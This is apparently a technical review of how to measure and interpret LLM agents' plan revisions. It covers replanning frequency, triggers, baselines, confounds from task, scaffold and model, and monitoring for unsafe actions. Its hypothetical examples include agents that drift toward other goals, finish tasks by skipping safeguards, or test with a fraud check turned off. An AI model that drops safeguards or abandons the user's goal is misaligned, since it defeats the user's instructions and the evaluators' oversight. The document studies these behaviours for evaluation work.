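Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat each step as a choice between keeping the old plan, *p*ₜ₋₁, and writing a new one, *p*ₜ. Let *V*(*c*ₜ, *p*) be the future reward the agent can expect if it follows plan *p*, given the context *c*ₜ of what it has seen so far. The planning advantage is the expected gain from a new plan:

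*A*(plan) = E[*V*(*c*ₜ, *p*ₜ) − *V*(*c*ₜ, *p*ₜ₋₁)].

The average E runs over the plans that the model might write. If the old plan is worth 0.30 and the possible new ones are worth 0.34 on average, the advantage is 0.04. It can also be negative, since a new plan may be worse than the old one. The agent should replan only when the advantage exceeds the cost, which has three parts:

*C*(plan) = *C*(tokens) + *C*(latency) + *C*(noise).

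The token cost grows with the length of the plan. The latency cost is the time spent planning, which is effectively zero in an environment that waits. The noise cost represents the harm from erratic behaviour, such as switching back and forth between subgoals:

*C*(noise) = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*).

Here *f* is the planning frequency, *Q* is the average quality of the plans, and *k* is a constant. With *k* = 1 and *Q* = 0.6, the formula gives a value of 0.4 for planning at every step (*f* = 1) and 0.1 for planning every four steps. An agent with *Q* = 0.9 can plan at every step and still have a value of 0.1. If the formula is right, a frequency that harms a weak planner may be harmless in a strong one. Paglieri and colleagues use this value to explain why frequent planning can hurt performance, but they never measure it.

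The advantage of replanning tends to grow as the old plan goes out of date, a process called plan drift. Drift is faster when the environment changes quickly, as on the fast grid, or when the plan contains errors. Detailed plans also go out of date sooner, so an agent that writes them will have to revise them more often. In chess, for example, "control the centre" remains good advice for longer than a specific sequence of moves.

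### Varying the planning frequency

Paglieri and colleagues tested the effect of planning frequency by prompting Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to never plan, to plan at every step, or to plan at fixed intervals such as every two, four or eight steps. They ran each version 100 times, with different random seeds, in two environments. In Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. In Partially Observable Graph Search, it looks for a target node in a network but sees only the connections near its current position, so it often has to change its route.

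Performance in both environments peaked at a middling frequency. In Crafter, the results included:

| When the agent plans | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used 69 times as many tokens as never planning and earned almost the same reward. Planning every four steps earned the most, but only about 9% more than planning at every step. These results are stronger evidence that both extremes are poor choices than that four is the right interval.

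In the graph search, Paglieri and colleagues counted a backtrack whenever the agent returned to the node it had been at two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most, but the one that never planned also backtracked a lot. The researchers suggest that constant planning made the agent keep changing its plan, while having no plan made its behaviour erratic. An evaluator who saw only the route could not tell which of these problems caused the backtracking.

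They also suggest that frequent planning may have filled the model's input with distracting text. That effect was probably limited, because their scaffold kept at most 16 observations and removed the old plan when the agent wrote a new one.

The best frequency also varied with the model. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the graph search when it never planned or planned every 16 steps, which usually meant one plan at the start. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy for this model to need a plan. Gemini also did much worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for private reasoning. A formatting problem like this could be mistaken for an effect of too much planning.

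These frequencies include every new plan, even one that repeated the old plan in different words, so none of them measures how often agents revised their plans.

### What training does to the count

Paglieri and colleagues also wanted an agent to decide for itself when to plan. Prompts such as "plan only when necessary" didn't work reliably, because the models often planned at every step or not at all. The researchers therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 Crafter runs by the 70B model, which had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for doing well in the game.

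The trained agent earned a reward of 0.387, slightly more than the 70B model's best result, and used 85% fewer tokens. Without the imitation stage, an agent that could choose when to plan earned only 0.210 after reinforcement learning, less than the 0.274 earned by a similar agent that never planned.

During reinforcement learning, the agent's score rose while its planning frequency fell. Paglieri and colleagues asked another language model to judge whether the agent had good reasons to replace its plans, such as the arrival of a monster. The share of plans that the agent replaced for a good reason rose from 35% after imitation alone to 41% after reinforcement learning, and the share that it completed within 15 steps rose from 16% to 20%. An evaluator who looked only at planning frequency might conclude that the agent had become less responsive, although it was replacing plans for better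 reasons.

These two shares leave about 39% of the trained agent's plans unaccounted for. Some probably took more than 15 steps to finish, but the agent may have dropped others without good reason. So even the best agent in the experiment may have made many unprompted revisions, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that a competent agent makes none.

In another experiment, Paglieri and colleagues trained agents with a reward penalty of 0, 0.001 or 0.005 for each token of a plan. The penalties led to fewer and shorter plans but hardly changed scores. The researchers suggest that a well-trained agent absorbs much of its planning into the model's weights and no longer needs to write it out. Alternatively, the written plans may have had little influence on the agent's actions by that stage. In either case, agents trained under different penalties need different baselines. The penalty may also make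 oversight harder, because people can't read or edit a plan that the agent doesn't write.

A training setting can change how often an agent replans. When Paglieri and colleagues loosened the constraint that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, the agent tended to plan only once, at the start of the game.

### Replanning on failure or at every step

A designer can have the agent plan the whole task and replan only when a tool call fails, rather than at a fixed interval. Otani and colleagues compared this approach with having the agent choose one call at a time. Their agents answered questions from databases and Wikipedia, such as whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company. The researchers tested four models and ran each configuration three times.

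Full plans and the step-by-step approach were about equally accurate in most cases. On one set of database questions, GPT-5-mini answered 90.1% correctly with full plans and 91.2% step by step, but it read an average of 21,144 tokens per question with full plans and 97,239 step by step. But full plans led by 15.4 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash on another set of database questions, and the step-by-step approach led by 9.8 points for Qwen3-235B on the Wikipedia questions.

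Otani and colleagues tested whether a step-by-step agent, which reads every result before it acts, recovers better from failures than an agent that uses full plans. They made the database tools require exact names and the search tool return only its top result. Accuracy usually fell by similar amounts under both approaches. With Gemini-3-Flash, however, the step-by-step agent sometimes lost much more accuracy and often got stuck. On the Wikipedia questions with the weaker search, it repeated an identical call in 66.9% of tasks, compared with 13.9% for the full-plan agent.

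Otani and colleagues conjecture that having to rewrite the rest of the plan makes the model more likely to change its strategy instead of retrying its last action. If so, giving an agent fewer chances to replan can lead to better revisions. They limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and think step-by-step planning may still be better when an agent has to explore.

An agent that replans only on failure should not replan when every tool works. It may also not replan when a tool returns a wrong answer in the right format, because the scaffold won't register a failure. A baseline for this kind of agent therefore has to include the number and type of failures it met.

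### Replanning when evidence contradicts the plan

A more selective trigger responds to evidence that the plan rests on a false assumption, even if no action has failed. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* tests such a trigger in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The agent watches its partner's movements and estimates which job the partner is doing, such as washing plates. It replans if the partner's recent actions would be unlikely if that estimate were right. To avoid overreacting to a single odd movement, it replans only if the estimate has been stable and confident and it hasn't replanned recently.

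The table below compares this trigger with the paper's three other rules. A "partner event" is a finished job or a relevant item in the partner's hands. Each cell gives the average reward, then the number of replans per game. Group 1 partners prefer plating and washing, and group 2 partners prefer chopping and cooking.

| Kitchen and partners | Contradiction | Every ten steps | Partner events | Judge model |
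|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, group 1 | 1533 / 2.0 | 1490 / 43.0 | 1510 / 169.0 | 1480 / 119.0 |
| Open, group 2 | 337 / 1.8 | 515 / 15.0 | 304 / 50.4 | 403 / 34.0 |
| Forced coordination, group 1 | 14 / 0.5 | 12 / 78.0 | 16 / 8.0 | 11 / 92.0 |

In the open kitchen with group 1, the agents earned nearly the same reward with anywhere from 2 to 169 replans. They shared a planner and received the same information, so the difference in counts came from what triggered each replan. A baseline count would be useless here unless it specified the trigger.

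Selective replanning wasn't always better. With group 2, the agent that replanned every ten steps earned a reward of 515, compared with 337 for the agent that replanned on contradictions, though that gap is uncertain because the contradiction agent's rewards had a standard deviation of 270 in this setting. In the forced-coordination kitchen, where the cooks depend closely on each other, every version did badly, whether it replanned 0.5 or 92 times. A low replanning count can therefore come from an agent that coordinates well or from one that achieves almost nothing.

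The paper also measures a form of under-revision, which is how often an agent chose or continued a job that didn't fit even though it had correctly identified its partner's job. In the open kitchen, an earlier LLM agent without the contradiction trigger made this mistake in 41% of the decisions where it had identified the partner's job, compared with 20% for the agent with the trigger. Both agents identified the partner's job with almost the same accuracy (78% and 79%), so the trigger mainly helped the agent act on what it already knew.

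### Revisions that match human plans less well

Judging an agent's revisions by comparing them with a plan written by a person can mislead an evaluator, as Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) show in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* They tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of the nearest branch of a shop. An agent wrote a list of subgoals and tried to complete each one with actions such as clicking and typing. If a subgoal failed after several attempts, the agent could replan once, either from its last success or from scratch.

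After GPT-5-nano agents replanned, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart in the agent's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what must be true before and after each action. Yet the agents completed more subgoals and more tasks. Aghzal and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the agents had learned about the websites on their first attempt.

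Some of the gain may come from having another try. The lower match with the human plan may also be partly an artefact, because agents that kept their old plan were instructed in the replanning prompt to list only the remaining steps. A comparison with the full human plan could then count finished steps as missing. The share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5% for PDDL plans but stayed at about 4% for plans in ordinary language, so such miscounting can't explain the whole result. The evaluator should at least check whether a revision works before treating its distance from a human plan as a sign of drift.

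The plans in the study also varied in detail. For the same tasks, human plans averaged 3.0 subgoals, PDDL plans 4.4, and plans in ordinary language 5.5. An agent with more subgoals has more opportunities to revise its plan, even if it's doing the same work.

### The cost of revising too little

An agent that rarely revises its plan can perform poorly when tools fail. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark with 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. They introduced faults in chosen tools, so they knew when an agent needed to respond and which responses would work. A fault could be temporary or permanent, and could produce an error message or a plausible-looking but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock.

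A temporary fault calls for a retry, which leaves the plan unchanged. A permanent fault calls for another route or, if there is none, for stopping. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models and counted a recovery when the agent responded in one of these suitable ways. Even with a prompt that warned about failures and explained how to recover, the average recovery rates were:

| Type of fault | Temporary | Permanent |
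|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Wrong result without an error message | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents were good at retrying a call after an obvious error, but much worse when they had to change their plan or stop. They did worst when they had to notice the problem themselves. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents trusting tool results too much, so that they accept a bad value and use it in later steps. Such a run may contain few revisions because the agent hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

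Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks without faults but only 6% when a tool permanently returned wrong results. The warning in the prompt raised this to about 25%. A baseline should therefore include the wording of the prompt, since an agent that expects failures may respond to them differently.

Success on ordinary tasks is also a poor criterion for choosing a competent agent for the baseline. Across six open-weight models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in task success without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that a model can get much better at completing tasks without improving much at revising its plans.

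An agent may also need to revise its plan when every tool still works. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gave agents travel-planning tasks in which each tool had a price and the agent had to reach its goal as cheaply as possible. In the hardest tasks with fixed prices, GPT-5 followed the exact cheapest sequence less than 75% of the time. When prices changed partway through, the figure fell to about 35%, either because the model kept its old plan or because it chose a poor new one. An evaluator who looks only for failed calls would miss some good reasons to revise, such as these price changes.

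### What a baseline must specify

A baseline needs a description of the conditions that produced it as well as a number:

- **Environment:** how quickly it changes, whether it waits while the agent plans, and which changes the agent can see.
- **Horizon:** how long the task takes, how far ahead the agent plans, and what makes it replan. In a short task, "every 16 steps" may mean only one plan.
- **Plan detail:** how many steps a typical plan contains and how specific they are.
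- **Failures met:** how many occurred, whether they were temporary or permanent, and whether the agent received an error message.

The evaluator also has to decide which runs count as competent. The baseline should come from runs that reached the goal, kept safeguards in place and responded suitably to any failures. Reaching the goal isn't enough on its own, because an agent can finish a task by skipping a safeguard.

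Suppose a team tests its coding agent on 50 tasks in a copy of the online shop. The tasks take 30 to 50 steps, the plans contain four to six steps, and the scaffold lets the agent replan whenever it wants. In the competent runs, the agent revises its plan about once for each permanent failure and almost never otherwise. A new run with five revisions and five permanent failures fits this baseline. A run with five revisions and no failures needs a closer look, and so does a run with five permanent failures and no revisions. If the team had recorded only an average of two revisions per run, it would have flagged the normal run along with the other two.

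## Controlling for task difficulty, scaffold and model

A baseline is useful only for runs made under similar conditions, but evaluators often have to compare runs that differ in several ways at once. A confound is a difference that affects both the revision rate and the outcome under study, so it can create a false link between them or hide a real one. Task difficulty, the scaffold and the model can all be confounds.

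### Harder tasks and longer runs

Hard tasks produce more failures and so more triggers for replanning, which means that even an agent that responds perfectly will revise its plan more often on them. They probably also offer more opportunities for a harmful shortcut.

In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) measured several patterns that a revision detector might pick up. They ran five combinations of scaffold and model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. They grouped the tasks by how long human annotators thought a fix would take. The table gives the share of runs with each pattern.

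| Pattern | Under 15 minutes | 15–60 minutes | Over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop: ten or more searches or reads in a row without an edit or test | 34.2% | 49.5% | 67.6% |
| Tool oscillation: repeated cycles of reading, changing and rereading a file, where the change fails or the agent undoes it | 3.4% | 6.7% | 13.8% |
| Phase oscillation: three or more switches between the same two kinds of work within six actions | 19.7% | 27.0% | 37.8% |

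A monitor that flagged tool oscillation would raise alarms four times as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. This comparison doesn't account for whether the agents did anything wrong.

Hard tasks also take longer, which gives an agent more chances to revise its plan. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of revising at every step, whatever happens. The chance of at least one revision in *n* steps is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 33% in a run of 20 steps and 70% in a run of 60. Dividing revisions by steps corrects for length in this case, but not if revisions cluster late in a run, when the agent has used up the obvious approaches. Longer runs also leave more time for an unsafe action, so the evaluator has to account for length when measuring unsafe actions too.

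### What the scaffold adds

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold whose planning component they could switch on or off. With planning on, the system prompt requires the agent to write a plan first for any task of about three or more steps. The agent must mark each step as completed as soon as it finishes and resend the complete list with every update. An agent that follows these instructions and runs into no problems on a five-step plan will therefore write the plan six times without revising it.

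The same scaffold can also prompt real revisions. If the agent makes the same failing call five times in a row, the scaffold inserts a reminder to try a different command or reconsider the plan. After eight such calls, it ends the run. If the reminder came after three calls instead, the same model would probably make more revisions.

Turning planning off removed the instructions, the reminders and the plan tool. Fan and colleagues compared the two conditions with four models, keeping the rest of the scaffold the same. Three of the models belong to one family, Nemotron-3, and differ in size. Results on SWE-bench Verified, with planning on and then off, were:

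| Model | Tasks solved | Median turns | Runs that ended without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% / 13.6% | 40 / 5 | 27.8% / 68.6% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% / 46.6% | 33 / 27 | 24.4% / 15.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% / 67.8% | 74 / 108 | 2.4% / 1.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% / 69.0% | 53 / 68 | 1.2% / 2.0% |

Without the planning component, the smallest model usually stopped before changing any code. The largest Nemotron model and the Mistral model ran longer, mostly checking fixes they had already made. Only the smallest model's change in success was statistically significant. Fan and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so the smaller differences may be noise.

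The planning component changed the number of turns per run, which is the denominator of a revision rate, raising it for some models and lowering it for others. If the 550B model revised its plan three times in a median run under both conditions, its rate would fall from 0.041 to 0.028 per turn only because it spent more turns checking. The revision counts aren't comparable either, because with planning off there is no plan tool to read and the evaluator needs another way to detect revisions.

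Scaffolds also differ in whether a run produces a plan to count. Shu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in two scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, on 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. It solved a similar share of the tasks in each. In Claude Code, 49.6% of runs made at least five file changes without first using a plan or to-do tool, compared with 0.4% in OpenCode. An evaluator who counted plan-tool updates and entered zero where there were none would have concluded that the same model was far more stable in Claude Code.

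### Plans that come from a summary

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a run no longer fits in the window, many scaffolds replace most of the history with a model-written summary, and the agent continues from that. Developers call this context compaction.

Compaction prompts often ask the summariser for a plan. A typical one, from *RECAP* (2026), asks for a handoff summary for "another agent" that includes the remaining work and clear next steps. *RECAP* then keeps only the original task, the summary and the latest action with its result. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, most of which ask for decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent can't distinguish the summariser's plans from facts established by the environment.

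Suppose the online shop's coding agent plans to edit the discount module, run the tests, update the documentation and commit. The scaffold summarises the history because the conversation has grown long, and the summary leaves out the documentation step. A detector will record a plan revision that looks unprompted, because nothing happened in the environment.

Such a revision can be harmful. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that an agent can lose task constraints if the summary leaves them out, so the missing step might have been a safeguard. The evaluator should keep the revision in the data, because deleting it would hide a real risk, but mark it as following a summary so that the model's judgement isn't wrongly blamed. The evaluator should also compare the plans before and after the revision.

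Compaction is also tied to task difficulty and run length, since only long runs fill the window. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with a small 32,000-token window, median runs lasted 20 to 30 turns without context management, because many runs overflowed the window and stopped. With some form of context management, the medians rose to between about 50 and 180 turns. Changing the window size can thus alter how many steps an agent takes, how often its context is summarized, and how many revisions it can make.

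### Different models on the same task

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) includes a task in which the correct fix to a Django bug was a single line. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 both attempted it in the SWE-agent scaffold, taking 37 and 36 actions respectively. Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made one edit, tested it several times and solved the task. GPT-4 repeatedly edited the code, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Neither the task nor the scaffold can explain this difference.

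Models also differ in how often their actions fail. In Shu and colleagues' OpenCode runs, the median share of failed actions was 4.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for GLM-5 and 17.6% for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 had many more occasions to revise its plan. The gap can be larger for patterns closer to replanning. Under LivePlan, a monitoring system, 95.5% of one model's runs showed oscillation, compared with 10.3% of another's.

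The effects of scaffold and model depend on each other, so a fixed correction for each scaffold and another for each model won't control for them. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that moving from SWE-agent to another scaffold, OpenHands, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate by 19.4 percentage points but Claude 4 Sonnet's by only 3.8. Fan and colleagues' planning component lengthened the smallest model's runs and shortened the largest's, so one correction for all models would be wrong there too.

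### How run length changed direction

Research on the length of coding agents' runs shows how much the choice of comparison matters. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, on two versions of SWE-bench, counting thoughts, actions and results as separate steps. Failed runs were longer on average than successful ones for every agent on both versions, by between 12.6% and 82.5%.

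Failed runs also varied more in length. On one version, the standard deviation for Prometheus was 101 steps in failed runs and 35 in successful ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues inferred that some failures end fairly quickly while others last unpredictably long, and suggested that early stopping or monitoring could save computation on attempts that would fail anyway.

However, they compared each agent's successes with its failures on different tasks. If agents fail more on hard tasks, and hard tasks take longer, failed runs will be longer even if an evaluator can learn nothing from length about how well the agent is working.

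Mehtiyev and Assunção tested this with 9,374 runs by 19 agents, built from 8 scaffolds and 14 models. Every agent had attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, apart from small gaps for three of them. On 416 of the tasks, some agents succeeded and others failed. No agent solved another 55, and every agent solved the remaining 29.

The researchers compared the length of each agent's successful and failed runs across all tasks. They also compared runs of the same task by subtracting the average length of the successful runs from the average length of the failed ones for each of the 416 contested tasks.

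| What stays fixed | What still varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Task difficulty | Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112% |
| The task | The agent | Successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks (63%) |

With the task fixed, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. A difference this consistent would be very unlikely by chance (*p* ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹). The opposite result arose because all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved.

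The findings undermine the use of length as a warning sign, and Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using it alone to detect failure. The findings are still consistent with Majgaonkar and colleagues' measurements, which the comparison by agent reproduced on a larger scale.

The comparison by task also doesn't show that taking more steps helps an agent, because it compares strong agents with weak ones, and the two tended to work differently. Agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1), as did agents that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50), though one agent that did almost no testing solved 78% of tasks. A strong agent may take more steps because it checks its work, and it may succeed because of that checking or because its model is better.

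Each comparison controls for one confound but not the other. Controlling for both by direct comparison would require several runs by the same agent on the same task, and the data contained only one run per agent on each task. The runs also came from public submissions made at different times, so changes in software or hardware may have contributed to the differences between them.

Length and revision count are different measures, but revisions accumulate over a run, so a raw revision count could easily change direction in the same way.

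### A reversal in revision counts

A hypothetical study has 500 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones. The evaluator divides the runs into those with few revisions and those with many, and counts how many in each group contained an unsafe action.

| Tasks | Few revisions | Many revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 200 (4%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Hard | 15 of 50 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All | 23 of 250 (9.2%) | 41 of 250 (16.4%) |

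On easy tasks, runs with many revisions were unsafe half as often as other runs, and they were also safer on hard tasks. But when the evaluator pools the tasks, runs with many revisions look almost twice as dangerous as the others.

Hard tasks made up 80% of the runs with many revisions, compared with 20% of the runs with few revisions. The pooled figures therefore mostly reflect the difference between hard and easy tasks, an example of Simpson's paradox.

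One remedy is to ask what the rates would be if both groups had the same mix of tasks. Half of all runs were on easy tasks, so the evaluator gives each class a weight of one half:

- Few revisions: ½ × 4% + ½ × 30% = 17%
- Many revisions: ½ × 2% + ½ × 20% = 11%

The adjusted difference is 6 percentage points in favour of many revisions, whereas the raw difference was 7.2 points against. This doesn't prove that revising makes an agent safer, because a rough 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 13 points in favour to 1 point against, which includes zero. The raw difference is statistically significant, with an interval from about 1 to 13 points against, but it is misleading because it comes from the wrong comparison.

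### A procedure for a fair comparison

An evaluator who can run new tests has better options than adjusting old data:

1. Repeat each task several times with the same agent. Differences between these runs can't come from the task, the scaffold or the model. Shu and colleagues, for example, ran a sample of 50 tasks three more times under each of their five combinations to measure how much runs varied.
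2. Fix the scaffold, including its prompts, plan tool, context limit, summary prompt and rule for stuck agents. To study one component, change only that component, as Fan and colleagues did with planning.
3. Inject the same failure into every run. Tie it to an event, such as the first time the agent runs the tests, because at step 10 one agent may be testing while another is still reading files. Researchers have also used injected failures in security workflows.
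4. Count revisions per trigger, and count unprompted revisions separately.
5. Compare runs within classes of similar difficulty, or fit a statistical model with an effect for each task and each agent.
6. Report what remains of the link between revisions and unsafe actions, beside the raw result.

Step 5 needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the runs under study. Human estimates and the size of the correct fix are convenient but unreliable. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that no agent solved, although the correct fix for each changed at most ten lines in one file and annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. The best agent found the right file every time but usually treated a symptom of the bug instead of its cause.

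The success rate of other agents is a better guide to task difficulty. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, refines this measure by estimating the difficulty of every task and the ability of every agent together, so that a strong agent's failure counts for more than a weak agent's. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) provides such estimates from 415,470 results on 17 benchmarks. It also notes that a task may look difficult because its environment makes a correct solution impossible. The evaluator should check for such tasks before classing them as "hard", since an agent may be right to abandon its plan on them.

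A statistical model can control for tasks and agents together. Let *P* be the probability that a run contains an unsafe action and *F* the number of revisions per trigger:

log[*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)] = task effect + agent effect + γ*F*.

The task effect allows some tasks to be riskier than others for every agent, and the agent effect allows some combinations of scaffold and model to be riskier than others on every task. γ measures the association between revision rate and unsafe actions after accounting for both effects. If γ is zero, the revision rate adds nothing to what the evaluator already knew from the task, scaffold and model. If γ is −0.5, one more revision per trigger is associated with about 39% lower odds of an unsafe action.

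This model can work with a single run per agent and task, but only by assuming that each task is equally hard for every agent, relative to the agent's ability. Repeated runs let the evaluator test that assumption.

We can separate the scaffold's effect from the model's only if some scaffolds are tested with several models and some models in several scaffolds. If every team tests its own model in its own scaffold, no calculation can separate the two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) faces a similar problem with scaffolds and benchmarks. If a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, we can't tell whether it performs well in general or just suits that benchmark, so the analysis relies on scaffolds that appear on several.

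Unsafe actions are often rare, which limits what any of these methods can find. If 2% of runs are unsafe and each task has five runs, about 90% of tasks will have no unsafe run, and comparisons within those tasks will provide no information about what distinguishes unsafe runs. A hierarchical model makes better use of such data, but it requires the stronger assumption that task effects come from a common distribution. The evaluator should report how many unsafe runs each class contained, so that readers can see when a result depends on one or two of them.

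Errors in the labels can remain after these adjustments. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that LLM judges wrongly accepted failed runs more often when a more competent agent had produced them. If a judge also misses unsafe actions by strong agents, and strong agents replan at a different rate from weak ones, the comparison will show a link between replanning frequency and the safety labels that comes from the judge's errors.

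### Failures the agent caused

An evaluator can also control for too much. Task difficulty is fixed before the run starts, but the number of failures depends partly on what the agent does. GPT-4 made 28 syntax errors on the Django task, and the task didn't cause them, since Claude 4 Sonnet completed it without any. Adjusting for the number of errors would treat them as outside GPT-4's control.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks, with one injected failure per task. Agent A revises its plan after each failure and makes no errors of its own. Agent B also revises its plan after each injected failure, but it makes 30 errors of its own and revises after each of those too.

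| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Injected failures | 10 | 10 |
| Failures the agent caused | 0 | 30 |
| Revisions | 10 | 40 |
| Revisions per failure | 1 | 1 |
| Revisions per task | 1 | 4 |

A and B revise their plans equally often per failure, but B revises its plan four times as often per task. The evaluator should record the source of each trigger and report both how the agents responded to the injected failures (A and B are equal) and how many triggers they created themselves (B averages three per task).

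The same caution applies to the length of the run and the number of summaries. An agent that repeats itself without making progress takes more steps and fills its context window sooner, so adjusting for either can remove part of the behaviour being studied. It's safer to control for the step limit and window size, which are set in advance. The estimate of task difficulty should also exclude the agent under test, because its failures would make its tasks look harder.

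Someone building a monitor may still want to know whether revisions help predict unsafe actions when the monitor already counts failures. Answering this requires adjusting for failures of every kind. If revisions don't improve the prediction, that may be because they provide the same information about risk as the failures.

Some failures come from the combination of model and scaffold. When Fan and colleagues gave Nemotron-3 30B only a command shell on a benchmark of command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended after it tried to call tools that the scaffold didn't provide. The model had learned to call those tools, and its runs averaged 71 turns with the full set available, compared with 15 with only the shell. When an evaluator sees such failures, they should test the model in another scaffold before drawing conclusions about either the model or the scaffold.

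## Judging whether revisions show responsiveness, incoherence or goal drift

If an agent still revises its plan more often than others after the evaluator has accounted for the task, the scaffold and the model, it may be responding well to feedback, losing track of its work or moving towards a different goal. The evaluator has to read the revisions to find out which.

### Four questions about one revision

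An evaluator can classify a revision by answering four questions:

1. Was there a trigger that the agent had seen? Only material in the model's input before the revision counts, including changes to the system prompt and summaries of earlier work.
2. Does the change answer the trigger? The new steps should deal with the cause of the problem or find out more about it.
3. Does the new plan still serve the assigned goal? The comparison is with the user's instructions, not with the previous plan, which may already have moved away from them.
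4. Are the safeguards still in the plan? They must come before the actions they protect, and any substitute must give the same protection.

If every answer is yes, the revision is responsive. If the plan still serves the goal but nothing triggered the change, or the change doesn't address the trigger, the revision points to incoherence. If the plan no longer serves the goal, the revision points to goal drift, even if it addresses a real trigger. The evaluator should record a missing safeguard whatever the other answers are, since an agent can respond sensibly to a broken tool and still remove a safeguard.

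Suppose the online shop's coding agent has to make the checkout page load faster. The user has told it to back up the database before changing it and to keep the fraud check on. The agent plans to back up the database, add an index that speeds up searches for orders, and time the page again. It might make any of these revisions:

- The agent adds the index, but the page is still slow, and a timing report shows that large product images take up most of the loading time. It decides to compress the images.
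- After the backup, the agent drops the index and plans to store recent results in a cache instead. It has seen nothing new since it chose the index, and it has already switched between the two ideas twice.
- The agent finds a note in which the marketing team complains that customers buy too few extras. It now plans to add product recommendations to the page, which will make it slower.

| Revision | Trigger seen? | Trigger answered? | Goal served? | Safeguards kept? | Reading |
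|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Responsive |
| Switch to a cache | No | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Incoherent |
| Add recommendations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Goal drift |

Evaluators can't always classify a revision when the agent makes it. Suppose the page keeps timing out during the test, so the agent plans to time a private copy with the fraud check off. The revision responds to the timeouts, but the user may have wanted the fraud check on everywhere or only in the live shop. The plan serves the goal if the agent uses the copy to find the slow part of the page, but not if it reports the copy's speed as its result. The evaluator should mark the revision as undecided, look at what the agent does next, and ask the user whether the instruction applies to private copies.

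It can also be hard to tell whether a revision addresses the problem that triggered it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, using Claude as the annotator. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong, but none of the responses removed the underlying error from the agents' state. The errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared after a further median gap of 67% of the run. A revision that deals only with the latest error message may therefore leave the original mistake in place. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often revisions repair mistakes in successful runs.

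### Incoherence as plan churn

A single unprompted revision is weak evidence of incoherence, but a series of them is stronger evidence. *The Irrational Machine* describes such a series, called plan churn, in robots. It can happen when a planner scores two routes almost equally. A tiny change in the estimated scores of a few map squares makes one route look better, and the next change favours the other. A planner that recalculates on every cycle of its control loop then keeps switching between them.

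The paper's detector requires frequent replans, large edits to the first few steps, and a lack of benefit, meaning that the new plans barely change the estimated cost (|*c*(old) − *c*(new)| < δ).

Suppose a robot replans eight times in ten ticks. Each time, three of its first four steps change, but the estimated cost moves by only about 0.1 from a starting value of 20. With limits of five replans, changes to half of the first four steps, and a cost change of 0.5, the detector reports churn. The same number of replans would have been reasonable if each new plan had lowered the estimated cost by several units.

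The main remedy is a margin, Δ, that a new plan must beat:

*c*(new) ≤ *c*(current) − Δ.

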